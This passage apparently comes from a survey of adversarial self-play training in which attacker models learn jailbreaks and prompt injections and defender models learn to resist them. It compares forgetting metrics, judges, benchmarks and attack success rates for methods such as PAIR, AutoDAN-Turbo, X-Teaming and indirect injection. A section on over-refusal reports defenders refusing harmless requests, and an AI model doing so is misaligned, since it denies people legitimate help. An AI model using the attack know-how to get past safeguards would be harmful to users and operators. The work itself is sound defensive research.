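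| Attacker | Original defender | After imitation | Iteration 5 | Iteration 10 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| After imitation | 16% | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Iteration 5 | 29% | 30% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Iteration 10 | 44% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| Iteration 15 | 55% | 53% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

Once reinforcement learning began, no later defender did worse than an earlier one against any of these attackers. There is no sign of cycling.

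ARLAS tested whether the saved attackers were responsible by training a version in which the defender met only the latest attacker. The full version's final attacker succeeded 41% of the time against that defender and 34% against the full version's defender. This comparison is biased towards the full version's defender, which had trained against earlier copies of the same attacker. But that defender also did better against the other version's attacker, which succeeded 6% of the time against it and 10% against the defender it had trained with.

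The two attackers differed far more than the two defenders. Against the original model, the attacker from full ARLAS succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 11% for the attacker trained without saved opponents. A defender that can still block old attacks may force the attacker to find new ones. But the experiment doesn't show whether the defender trained without saved opponents lost that ability, because it didn't test that defender against earlier versions of its own attacker.

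### Keeping past opponents for both sides

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) saves past defenders as well as past attackers. Its attacker can place several injections within one task and revise each one based on how the agent reacted to the previous one. Training against old defenders gives the attacker practice with different reactions, and training against old attackers helps the defender retain what it has learned.

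The defender, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, faced 1,187 test cases with an attacker that adapts during the task:

| Training | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Joint training, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint training, current and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by fine-tuning | 0.2% | 76.2% |

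Training against past opponents lowered attack success by only 2.4 percentage points. Each defender was tested three times but trained only once, so a second training run might change the gap.

In a separate comparison with one run per version, the defender completed 51.7% of tasks safely when neither side trained against past opponents, 52.2% when only the defender did, 52.7% when only the attacker did and 54.1% when both did. These differences are also small, and they fit the idea that training against past opponents helps both sides but don't establish it.

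Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues ran the saved attackers against two stronger models and kept examples in which those models avoided the attack and finished the task. They then trained the defender to imitate these examples, along with some successful tasks in which no injection appeared. Past attackers may therefore be more valuable as a source of good examples than as opponents for the defender to practise against.

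### Saving attackers or saving attacks

A saved attacker can write new injections for tasks it has never seen, but it takes far more storage than saved prompts. At two bytes per parameter, 15 copies of a 14-billion-parameter model would fill about 420 gigabytes, while a pool of 4,000 prompts of 1,000 characters each needs about 4 megabytes.

*AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains web agents inside a model that simulates websites, uses the method that needs less compute. It stores the text of earlier attacks and reruns them on the current agent to get up-to-date results. This avoids stale scores in much the same way as the replay pools of Safety Self-Play and DACE. But a defender can memorise stored attacks more easily than those of an attacker that keeps writing new ones, so resisting stored attacks is weaker evidence that the defender has kept a general skill.

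### What Safety Self-Play's reward curves mean

In Safety Self-Play, Wang and colleagues look for signs of forgetting in the rewards during training. Without the replay pool, the attacker's and defender's average rewards moved in opposite directions and oscillated around 0.5, with no upward trend. The researchers interpret this as a cycle of catastrophic forgetting, in which each side overfits to its current opponent. With the pool, the rewards no longer mirrored each other and both tended to rise, which the researchers take as a sign that both roles were improving.

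The mirroring says nothing about forgetting, because the two rewards for any fresh attack always add up to 1.

Oscillation around 0.5 has at least three possible causes:

- **Both sides are improving at the same rate.** A chess program that plays against itself will keep scoring about 50% even as it goes from beginner to champion.
- **Neither side is changing, and the movement is noise.** Safety Self-Play used batches of eight. If the five possible scores were equally likely, the average reward would typically stray about 0.13 from 0.5. If every score were either 1 or 5, with equal chances, it would stray about 0.18.
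- **The defender is gaining and losing the same defences.** Only this explanation involves forgetting.

Results from outside the training game support the first explanation more than the other two. Even without replay, self-play made the Qwen model far more resistant to six known attacks. A defender that had only cycled through the same defences would be unlikely to improve that much, so the model probably made real progress despite the flat curves. It could still have forgotten some of what it learned.

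The joint rise needs a different explanation. The attacker's and defender's rewards from the same games always add up to 1, so they cannot both increase, and the curves with the pool must include rewards from different games. The attacker replays goals on which its attacks failed, and the defender replays prompts that beat it. Both averages can rise if the curves include these replays.

Suppose half of each batch is fresh and half is replayed, and the fresh games give each side 0.5 on average. If each side's average on its replayed failures rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its overall average rises from 0.35 to 0.65, even though the fresh games are as even as before. Both sides would have made real progress, but on different old problems. The attacker would have learned to achieve goals it had previously failed at, and the defender would have learned to stop stored prompts, many from earlier attackers.

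The averages could also rise without any learning. Some items enter the pool through bad luck and will do better on the next try. If fresh items earn 0.5 and replayed items earn 0.7 throughout, each average rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as the replayed share of the batch grows from nothing to half. Separate curves for fresh and replayed games would help distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues also don't test later defenders against saved attackers. Such a test would show directly whether the defender was forgetting.

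### What the changing pool can hide

Wang and colleagues also argue that the model had fixed most of its early failures because new attacks gradually replaced old ones in the defender's pool. This turnover alone is not enough to show improvement, because a single lucky refusal removes an attack, so old attacks would gradually disappear even if the defender never improved.

The pool could also make forgetting look like the discovery of a new attack. If the defender loses its resistance to an attack that has already left the pool, and the attacker then writes a similar prompt, that prompt will count as new in the pool's history.

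### DACE's forgetting statistic

*DACE* gives forgetting an exact definition. It takes the attacks that beat the defender at an early time t₀ and tests them again on the defender at a later time t. The statistic is

F(t₀, t) = average of [ success rate at t − success rate at t₀ ]

where the average is over all the attacks in the set. The defender has forgotten if F is greater than some small positive tolerance.

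The weakness is the starting point. The set contains only attacks that worked at t₀, when the defender had not yet learned to stop them. For an attack that succeeds 80% of the time at first, 10% later and 70% at the end, the statistic is

0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1

The negative result counts as no forgetting, even though the defender has lost nearly all the resistance it had gained. F is positive only if the attacks end up more successful than they were when they first worked.

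Researchers also need fresh attempts against the old defender to estimate an attack's success rate at t₀. An attack may enter the set because of one lucky success. If they used that same attempt for the estimate, the initial rate would be 100% and F could never be positive.

A better measure compares the current result with the defender's best earlier result on the same attack:

forgetting = average of [ success rate now − lowest earlier success rate ]

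This gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the example. Similar measures are common in research on continual learning, which studies models that learn a series of tasks.

The comparison has to be made separately for each attack or style. In the two-style example, the average success rate across both styles is 40% after round 2 and again after round 3, so it doesn't show the cycle. Forgetting after round 3 is zero for role-play and 60 percentage points for false authority, an average of 30 points. DACE's statistic would be −40 points.

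Choosing the best earlier result introduces its own bias, because some results are low by chance. If an attack always works 10% of the time and researchers try it ten times at each of five checkpoints, there is an 88% chance that at least one checkpoint records no successes. The defender would then appear to have forgotten something even though nothing had changed. Researchers should therefore use one set of attempts to identify the best checkpoint and a second set to measure the success rate there.

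### Old attacks against DACE's final defender

*DACE* includes a direct test of old attacks, for versions with and without replay. The researchers took 4,000 attacks that each version had stored around a given training step and ran them against that version's final defender:

| Version | Attacks from step 100 | Attacks from step 200 | Attacks from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
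| Without the coverage reward | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Without the attacker's initial lessons | 9.7% | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| Without replay | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks were nearly twice as successful as the newest. An attacker usually gets stronger with practice, so its early attacks should be easier to stop. A defender that had overfitted to recent attacks would show the opposite pattern, as this one did. All three versions with replay did slightly better against the oldest attacks than against the newest. Each version was trained only once, but chance is a less likely explanation because all three agree.

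By DACE's definition, though, the version without replay probably did not forget. Every stored attack had beaten the defender at least once, so the average success rate at the time was probably above 24.5%, which would make F negative. The results also don't show how well the defender resisted those attacks halfway through training. It may have learned to stop them and then forgotten, or it may never have fully learned because it was trained on them less. Testing the same attacks on every saved defender would show which happened.

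The defenders with replay could also have trained on the prompts used to test them, so some of the difference between 7.3% and 24.5% may come from memorisation. Researchers could check this by setting aside some attacks from each stage, never replaying them, and testing only on those. Each version was also tested on its own stored attacks, and these sets may have differed in difficulty.

*DACE* says that defenders in earlier systems such as MAGIC forget old attacks, but this test covered only versions of DACE and did not run MAGIC's defender against MAGIC's earlier attacks.

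### DACE's cross-play table

*DACE*'s cross-play table reports attack success on HarmBench for attackers and defenders from different rounds of the full system. It avoids the problem of memorised prompts because the saved attackers write their attacks instead of drawing them from the pool. Attack success fell as each attacker faced later defenders and rose as each defender faced later attackers. When attacker and defender came from the same round, attacks succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time. Attackers from earlier rounds than the defender succeeded at most 1.88% of the time.

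This is good evidence that the full system's defenders kept their resistance to past attackers, though the differences within the table are tiny. The percentages match whole numbers of successes out of the 320 HarmBench goals that *DACE* uses elsewhere, which would make 1.88% six successes and 1.56% five.

The low rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o classified 12.2% of the final defender's answers to unaltered HarmBench requests as harmful. An attack success rate below 4% in the cross-play table therefore probably reflects the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, which is DACE's default judge and the source of its training rewards. A stricter judge might reveal losses that the table doesn't show.

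There is no matching table for the version without replay, so it isn't clear how much the pool contributed to this stability. In GPT-Red's cross-play table, later attackers beat nearly every version of the defender more often than earlier ones did, which is stronger evidence of the attacker's progress than of what the defender retained.

### AgentSafeEvo's defenders improved without replay

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker more freedom than ARLAS does. The attacker writes a complete task for an AI agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the information the tools return. Any of these can contain an attack. The defender then attempts the task several times.

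A judge scores each attempt +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for doing the legitimate part of the task. The defender's reward is the sum, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. Both models start from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and train with GRPO.

The system also gives extra weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. For several tasks written from the same seed, the weight of task *i* is

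wᵢ = 1 + λ × (σᵢ − σ̄) / largest |σ − σ̄|

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task, σ̄ is the average of these deviations, and λ controls how strongly they affect the weights. If four tasks have deviations of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and λ is 0.5, their weights are 0.5, 0.83, 1.17 and 1.5. The first task might be one the defender always fails in the same way. The defender can't learn anything from it with GRPO, so the attacker gets only half the usual credit for writing it.

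To find out whether the attacker needed to keep learning, the researchers compared the system with a frozen attacker. That attacker still wrote new tasks throughout training, but its weights never changed. Agent-SafetyBench and MSB are tests of agent safety, and ALFWorld tests planning:

| Attacker during training | Attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | Attack success, MSB | ALFWorld accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
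| No safety training | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% |
| Frozen | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| Learning, no weighting | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| Learning, both models weighted | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% |
| Learning, only attacker weighted | 14.1% | 28.5% | 29.1% |

The effect of a learning attacker is the difference between 31.0% and 22.9%, because the full system's 17.8% also reflects the weighting. Weighting only the attacker's updates gave the lowest attack success, but it eliminated the defender's gain in planning.

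A frozen attacker can't make the defender forget old attacks by changing its style, but training against one still produced the weaker defender. In this system, the benefit of training against new attacks outweighed any harm from forgetting, though the comparison doesn't measure how much the defender forgot.

AgentSafeEvo's cross-play table reports how attackers and defenders from different stages of training performed against each other on 100 held-out seeds. Later defenders did better against every attacker, including the earliest, even though training used no replay and paired only the current attacker with the current defender.

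The seeds may have helped by keeping old kinds of attack in training as the attacker changed, since each seed gives the attacker a scenario and an intent, and the training data cover six kinds of attack. The attacker may also have been under little pressure to abandon old kinds, because its final version still succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final defender, compared with 92.6% against the original. Cycling starts when a style stops working and the attacker moves on, and AgentSafeEvo's training may have ended before that happened.

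## Do the trained defences hold against attacks they never met?

Training against an automated attacker usually makes a defender more resistant to other attacks too, but the protection weakens against unfamiliar or persistent attackers. DACE's defender stopped most attacks from PAIR, which refines a prompt after seeing each reply, but attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded on 79.1% of goals. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, did much better in OpenAI's own tests, but GPT-Red wrote most of the attacks in them.

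### What counts as a new attack

A defender that refuses an old attack may only have memorised its wording. To resist a new kind of attack, it has to recognise a harmful aim in an unfamiliar form. The tests below run roughly from easiest to hardest:

| What is new | What could make a defender fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same attacker | It memorised individual prompts | Unused GPT-Red attacks |
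| The automated attacker | It learned one attacker's habits | PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo |
| The domain | It is wary only in familiar tasks | Coding tasks left out of training |
| The number of turns | It judges each message alone | X-Teaming |
| People who adapt to the defence | It has any weakness they can find | A live competition |

The order is only approximate, because attack strength and the number of attempts also matter. With GPT-4o as the judge, 25.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts beat DACE's defender, compared with 17.8% for PAIR, even though the training seeds also came from WildJailbreak.

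### Why Safety Self-Play and DACE cannot be ranked

Safety Self-Play and DACE both trained Qwen2.5-7B and then tested it with attackers that had played no part in training. The results look very different:

| Attack | Original model, Safety Self-Play's tests | After Safety Self-Play | Original model, DACE's tests | After DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85.2% | 1.7% | 43.9% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 80.4% | 2.4% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
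| TAP | 75.1% | 1.4% | 63.8% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | – | – | 75.0% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn) | – | – | 94.9% | 79.1% |

Safety Self-Play appears to be about seven times as resistant to PAIR, but that figure compares results from two different sets of tests. Before either group trained the model, PAIR's success rate against it was 80.4% in one set and 44.4% in the other, so this 36-point gap must come from the tests themselves.

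The measured rate of harmful answers can depend heavily on the judge. In *DACE*, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o scored answers to the same 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, which no attacker had rewritten. They found similar shares of the original model's answers harmful, 25.0% and 25.6% respectively. For DACE's defender, Qwen3Guard found 0.9% harmful and GPT-4o found 12.2%.

*DACE* attributes its near-zero results to using the same judge for training and testing, but that may be only part of the explanation. When the researchers trained another version with WildGuard as the judge instead of Qwen3Guard, Qwen3Guard again flagged 0.9% of the answers as harmful. Perhaps Qwen3Guard tends to miss the kinds of harmful answer that remain after safety training. Results from the same judge can also vary with the test procedure. Under another procedure, GPT-4o flagged only 6.2% of the DACE defender's answers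 to these requests as harmful.

The results also depend on how success is defined. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response scores at least 3 out of 5, and their test judge follows the same guidelines that set the training rewards. In DACE's tests of automated attackers, GPT-4o also used a five-point scale. A higher cut-off on either scale would lower the success rate without any change in the defender.

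The attackers may also have had different numbers of attempts, and more attempts would raise the success rate against the same defender. In DACE's tests, PAIR could refine its prompt for up to 20 rounds and keep the best attempt. Wang and colleagues don't give a limit for their attacks.

The harmful goals also differed. DACE's automated attackers used 320 goals from HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues drew on HarmBench and AdvBench. Wang and colleagues removed test goals that also appeared in their training data, but that data came partly from HarmBench, so similar topics could remain. They also list AutoDAN-Turbo among their attacks but give no results for it against their defender, so DACE's 42.8% cannot be compared with theirs.

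### Comparisons within the same tests

Comparisons are more reliable when several defenders face the same test. *DACE* took its Self-RedTeam and MAGIC figures from the MAGIC paper and followed that paper's procedure. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, including plain harmful requests that no attacker had rewritten:

| Attack | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 19.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
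| GCG | 22.5% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN | 30.3% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |

All three defenders did better than the original model in every row, so training against one attacker gave some protection against others. DACE's advantage over MAGIC is clearest against PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. Against TAP, they differ by only seven goals out of 320, and each result comes from a single training run, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

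GCG's low success rate against DACE is limited evidence that the defence is strong. GCG succeeded less often than plain requests, so its strings of odd characters gave the attacker no advantage. The tests optimised each string against another model before sending it to the defender. An attacker with access to the defender's weights could optimise strings directly against it, which would be a harder test.

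The starting model also made a large difference. PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of goals against the DACE-trained Llama 3.1 8B and TAP on 10.0%, far below the Qwen figures. AutoDAN-Turbo remained the most successful attack, at 22.8%. It can draw on its library of strategies, so it may soon try another approach if the defender blocks one.

### Attacks over several turns

DACE's defender trained only on single prompts, so a conversation that reveals its aim gradually is a new kind of attack. The researchers tested this with X-Teaming on 158 goals from HarmBench. For each goal, X-Teaming prepared ten strategies, and the goal counted as broken if any of them worked:

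| Defender | Goals broken | Individual strategies that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 94.9% | 50.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 89.9% | 50.4% |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 43.0% |
| DACE | 79.1% | 37.5% |

The 79.1% for DACE is high partly because the attacker had ten tries at each goal. Only 37.5% of the individual strategies worked. If the tries had succeeded independently at that rate, the attacker would have broken about 99% of the goals, so the defender must have resisted some goals much more consistently than others.

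Training on single prompts therefore gave only a little protection in conversations. Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of individual strategies by only 0.3 percentage points. Even DACE's defender failed against more than a third of these strategies.

### GPT-5.6's tests

After GPT-Red had finished its self-play training against many defenders, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, a much larger model, to resist such attacks.

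Wallace and colleagues first estimated the strength of GPT-Red's attacks by running each one several times against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and the entire domain of agentic coding, in which an AI agent works with files and software tools. The main results on indirect injections were:

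| Test | Who wrote the attacks? | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and coding | GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Copy of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Stored attacks from the competition | People | No | None succeeded |

The adaptive attacker in the second row looks less dangerous than the attacks in the first because the first test used attacks that had already succeeded, while the second averaged over all of GPT-Red's new attempts, including the weak ones. Some tests contained ambiguous cases or grading errors, which could prevent any model from scoring 100%.

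Selecting the strongest attacks makes the test harder but also biases it, because some attacks may have ranked highly by luck and would do worse in a second test even against the same defender. Running each attack several times reduces this bias, but it could still explain some of GPT-5.6's apparent resistance.

GPT-5.6 also resisted direct injections much better than GPT-5.1. It withstood 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues had trained GPT-5.1 to follow the instruction hierarchy, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker.

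### How independent were GPT-5.6's tests?

GPT-Red wrote the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and most of those used to test it, including the attacks in five of the six direct-injection tests. GPT-5.6 may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-Red's writing habits. Testing on new tasks doesn't remove this problem if GPT-Red still writes the attacks.

The human attacks are a better check. GPT-5.6 appeared to fail against one of them, but Wallace and colleagues inspected the case and found a grading error. However, people had written these attacks for other models in late 2025 and could not revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's responses. Dziemian and colleagues had found that attacks on a weak model often fail against a strong one, so a newer model might have stopped most of these attacks even without training against GPT-Red.

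To measure GPT-Red's contribution, OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison at this scale. Comparing GPT-5.6 with earlier releases cannot isolate GPT-Red's effect, because the models also differ in general ability and every OpenAI production model since GPT-5.2 had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The smaller experiment, in which self-play attackers produced more robust defenders than fixed attackers did, is better evidence of a causal effect.

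### Results for newer models

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injections. In results OpenAI updated in August 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often, at rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

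Averages can also hide weak points. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June, Sol scored 1.000 for resisting injections through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, but 0.910 for resisting injections through function calling, in which the model uses tools defined by a developer. The security company NeuralTrust, which reports these scores, points out that agents do much of their work through function calling.

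GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from a German IT company, reports that the model stopped 99.99% of direct injections but failed in 8.5% of tests with indirect ones, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is higher than Sol's 3.77%, but the later test may have used harder attacks, so the difference doesn't show that robustness declined. Both Astra and Sol show a large gap between direct and indirect attacks.

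OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates tests of fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injections. This is useful because success in one kind of test may not carry over to the others. GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on single prompt injections, so its defensive benefits may be smaller for the first two.

### Persistent attackers and people

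A low success rate per attempt can still leave a model vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat describes an Anthropic test in which attacks on an AI agent succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The attempts were clearly not independent, since a 17.8% chance each time would have produced at least one success within ten tries in 86% of cases. Some tasks were probably much easier to attack than others.

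The agent, which SuperAlign identifies as Claude Opus 4.6, was operating a computer through its graphical interface. The same model had a 0% failure rate after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so the kind of task can matter more than the number of attempts.

*DACE* offers another comparison of single and repeated attempts, this time against leading models that had not trained with its attacker. The attacker either wrote one prompt or supplied prompts for AutoDAN-Turbo's longer search:

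| Defender | One attempt | With AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 20.9% |

The longer search made the attacks at least five times as successful. The figures for GPT-5.5 would probably have been higher without an external filter, which blocked some harmful prompts before they reached the model.

Automated attackers only stand in for people who can study a defence and change their approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to a defence could defeat many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

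Human attackers don't always succeed, however. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to make an email agent reveal a secret. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit instructions not to reveal credentials or obey commands in emails. Nobody obtained the secret in 6,000 attempts. This is encouraging, but the challenge tested only one agent and one secret, and the same model was far more vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface.

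Neither Wang and colleagues nor *DACE* tested whether people could break their finished defenders. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues only replayed old human attacks. A stronger test would be to give people repeated access to the trained defender and pay them for each new kind of attack that worked.

### Over-refusal as a sign of shallow learning

A defender can stop many new attacks by refusing anything that looks suspicious, but it may then refuse harmless requests too, as the CHASE defender did with questions about fiction. Over-refusal can therefore be a sign that a defender has learned surface patterns rather than how to recognise harm.

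After Safety Self-Play training, which used only harmful goals, Qwen refused 25.3% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, Llama 24.6% and Mistral 24.1%. Wang and colleagues do not report refusal rates for the original models, so training may not have caused all of these refusals.

DACE's training included harmless prompts written to look like attacks. The table shows how often its defenders answered similar prompts from WildJailbreak, as well as harmless questions from XSTest, with Qwen3Guard as the judge:

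| Starting model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | XSTest, before | XSTest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0% | 98.8% | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 96.0% | 90.8% | 89.4% |

The smaller Qwen model became much safer without refusing more of these prompts. On XSTest, it answered 90.4% of the questions both before and after training, as judged by GPT-4o. So the model had not simply learned to refuse suspicious wording, at least in these two tests. XSTest is the better evidence because WildJailbreak also supplied training seeds. The larger Qwen model and Llama became slightly more likely to refuse, but the change on XSTest was only four questions out of 250 for each.

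Wallace and colleagues say they also tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal, but they give no refusal rate in their main results. Without one, it is difficult to know whether GPT-5.6 became more resistant but also more likely to ignore legitimate instructions.

### What training cost in general ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Wang and colleagues tested the Qwen model on mathematics, programming and knowledge before and after Safety Self-Play:

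| Test | Original model | After Safety Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.6 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.5 | 72.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 36.4 | 34.8 |

Llama's and Mistral's scores also fell on all six tests, most of all on GSM8K, where Llama's dropped from 84.5 to 75.3. A loss of 6.9 points on MMLU is substantial for training meant to change only safety, although Wang and colleagues describe performance as well preserved, and their system did retain more ability than several other defences.

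DACE shows that such a loss is not inevitable. Training barely changed its Qwen defender's MMLU score, which went from 73.3% to 73.5%, and raised the model's win rate on everyday instructions from 33.7% to 36.0%, though its GPQA score fell from 34.2% to 32.4%. The two papers' MMLU scores for the original model differ by more than six points, so only the changes within each paper are comparable.

Several differences could explain why Safety Self-Play reduced general ability and increased over-refusal more than DACE did. Safety Self-Play used one model as both attacker and defender and trained it only on harmful goals, whereas DACE trained a separate attacker and also gave the defender harmless prompts. La Malfa and colleagues also found that a small model lost general ability when it learned both roles. Adding harmless prompts to Safety Self-Play, with everything else unchanged, would show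 whether their absence caused the loss of ability, the over-refusal or both.
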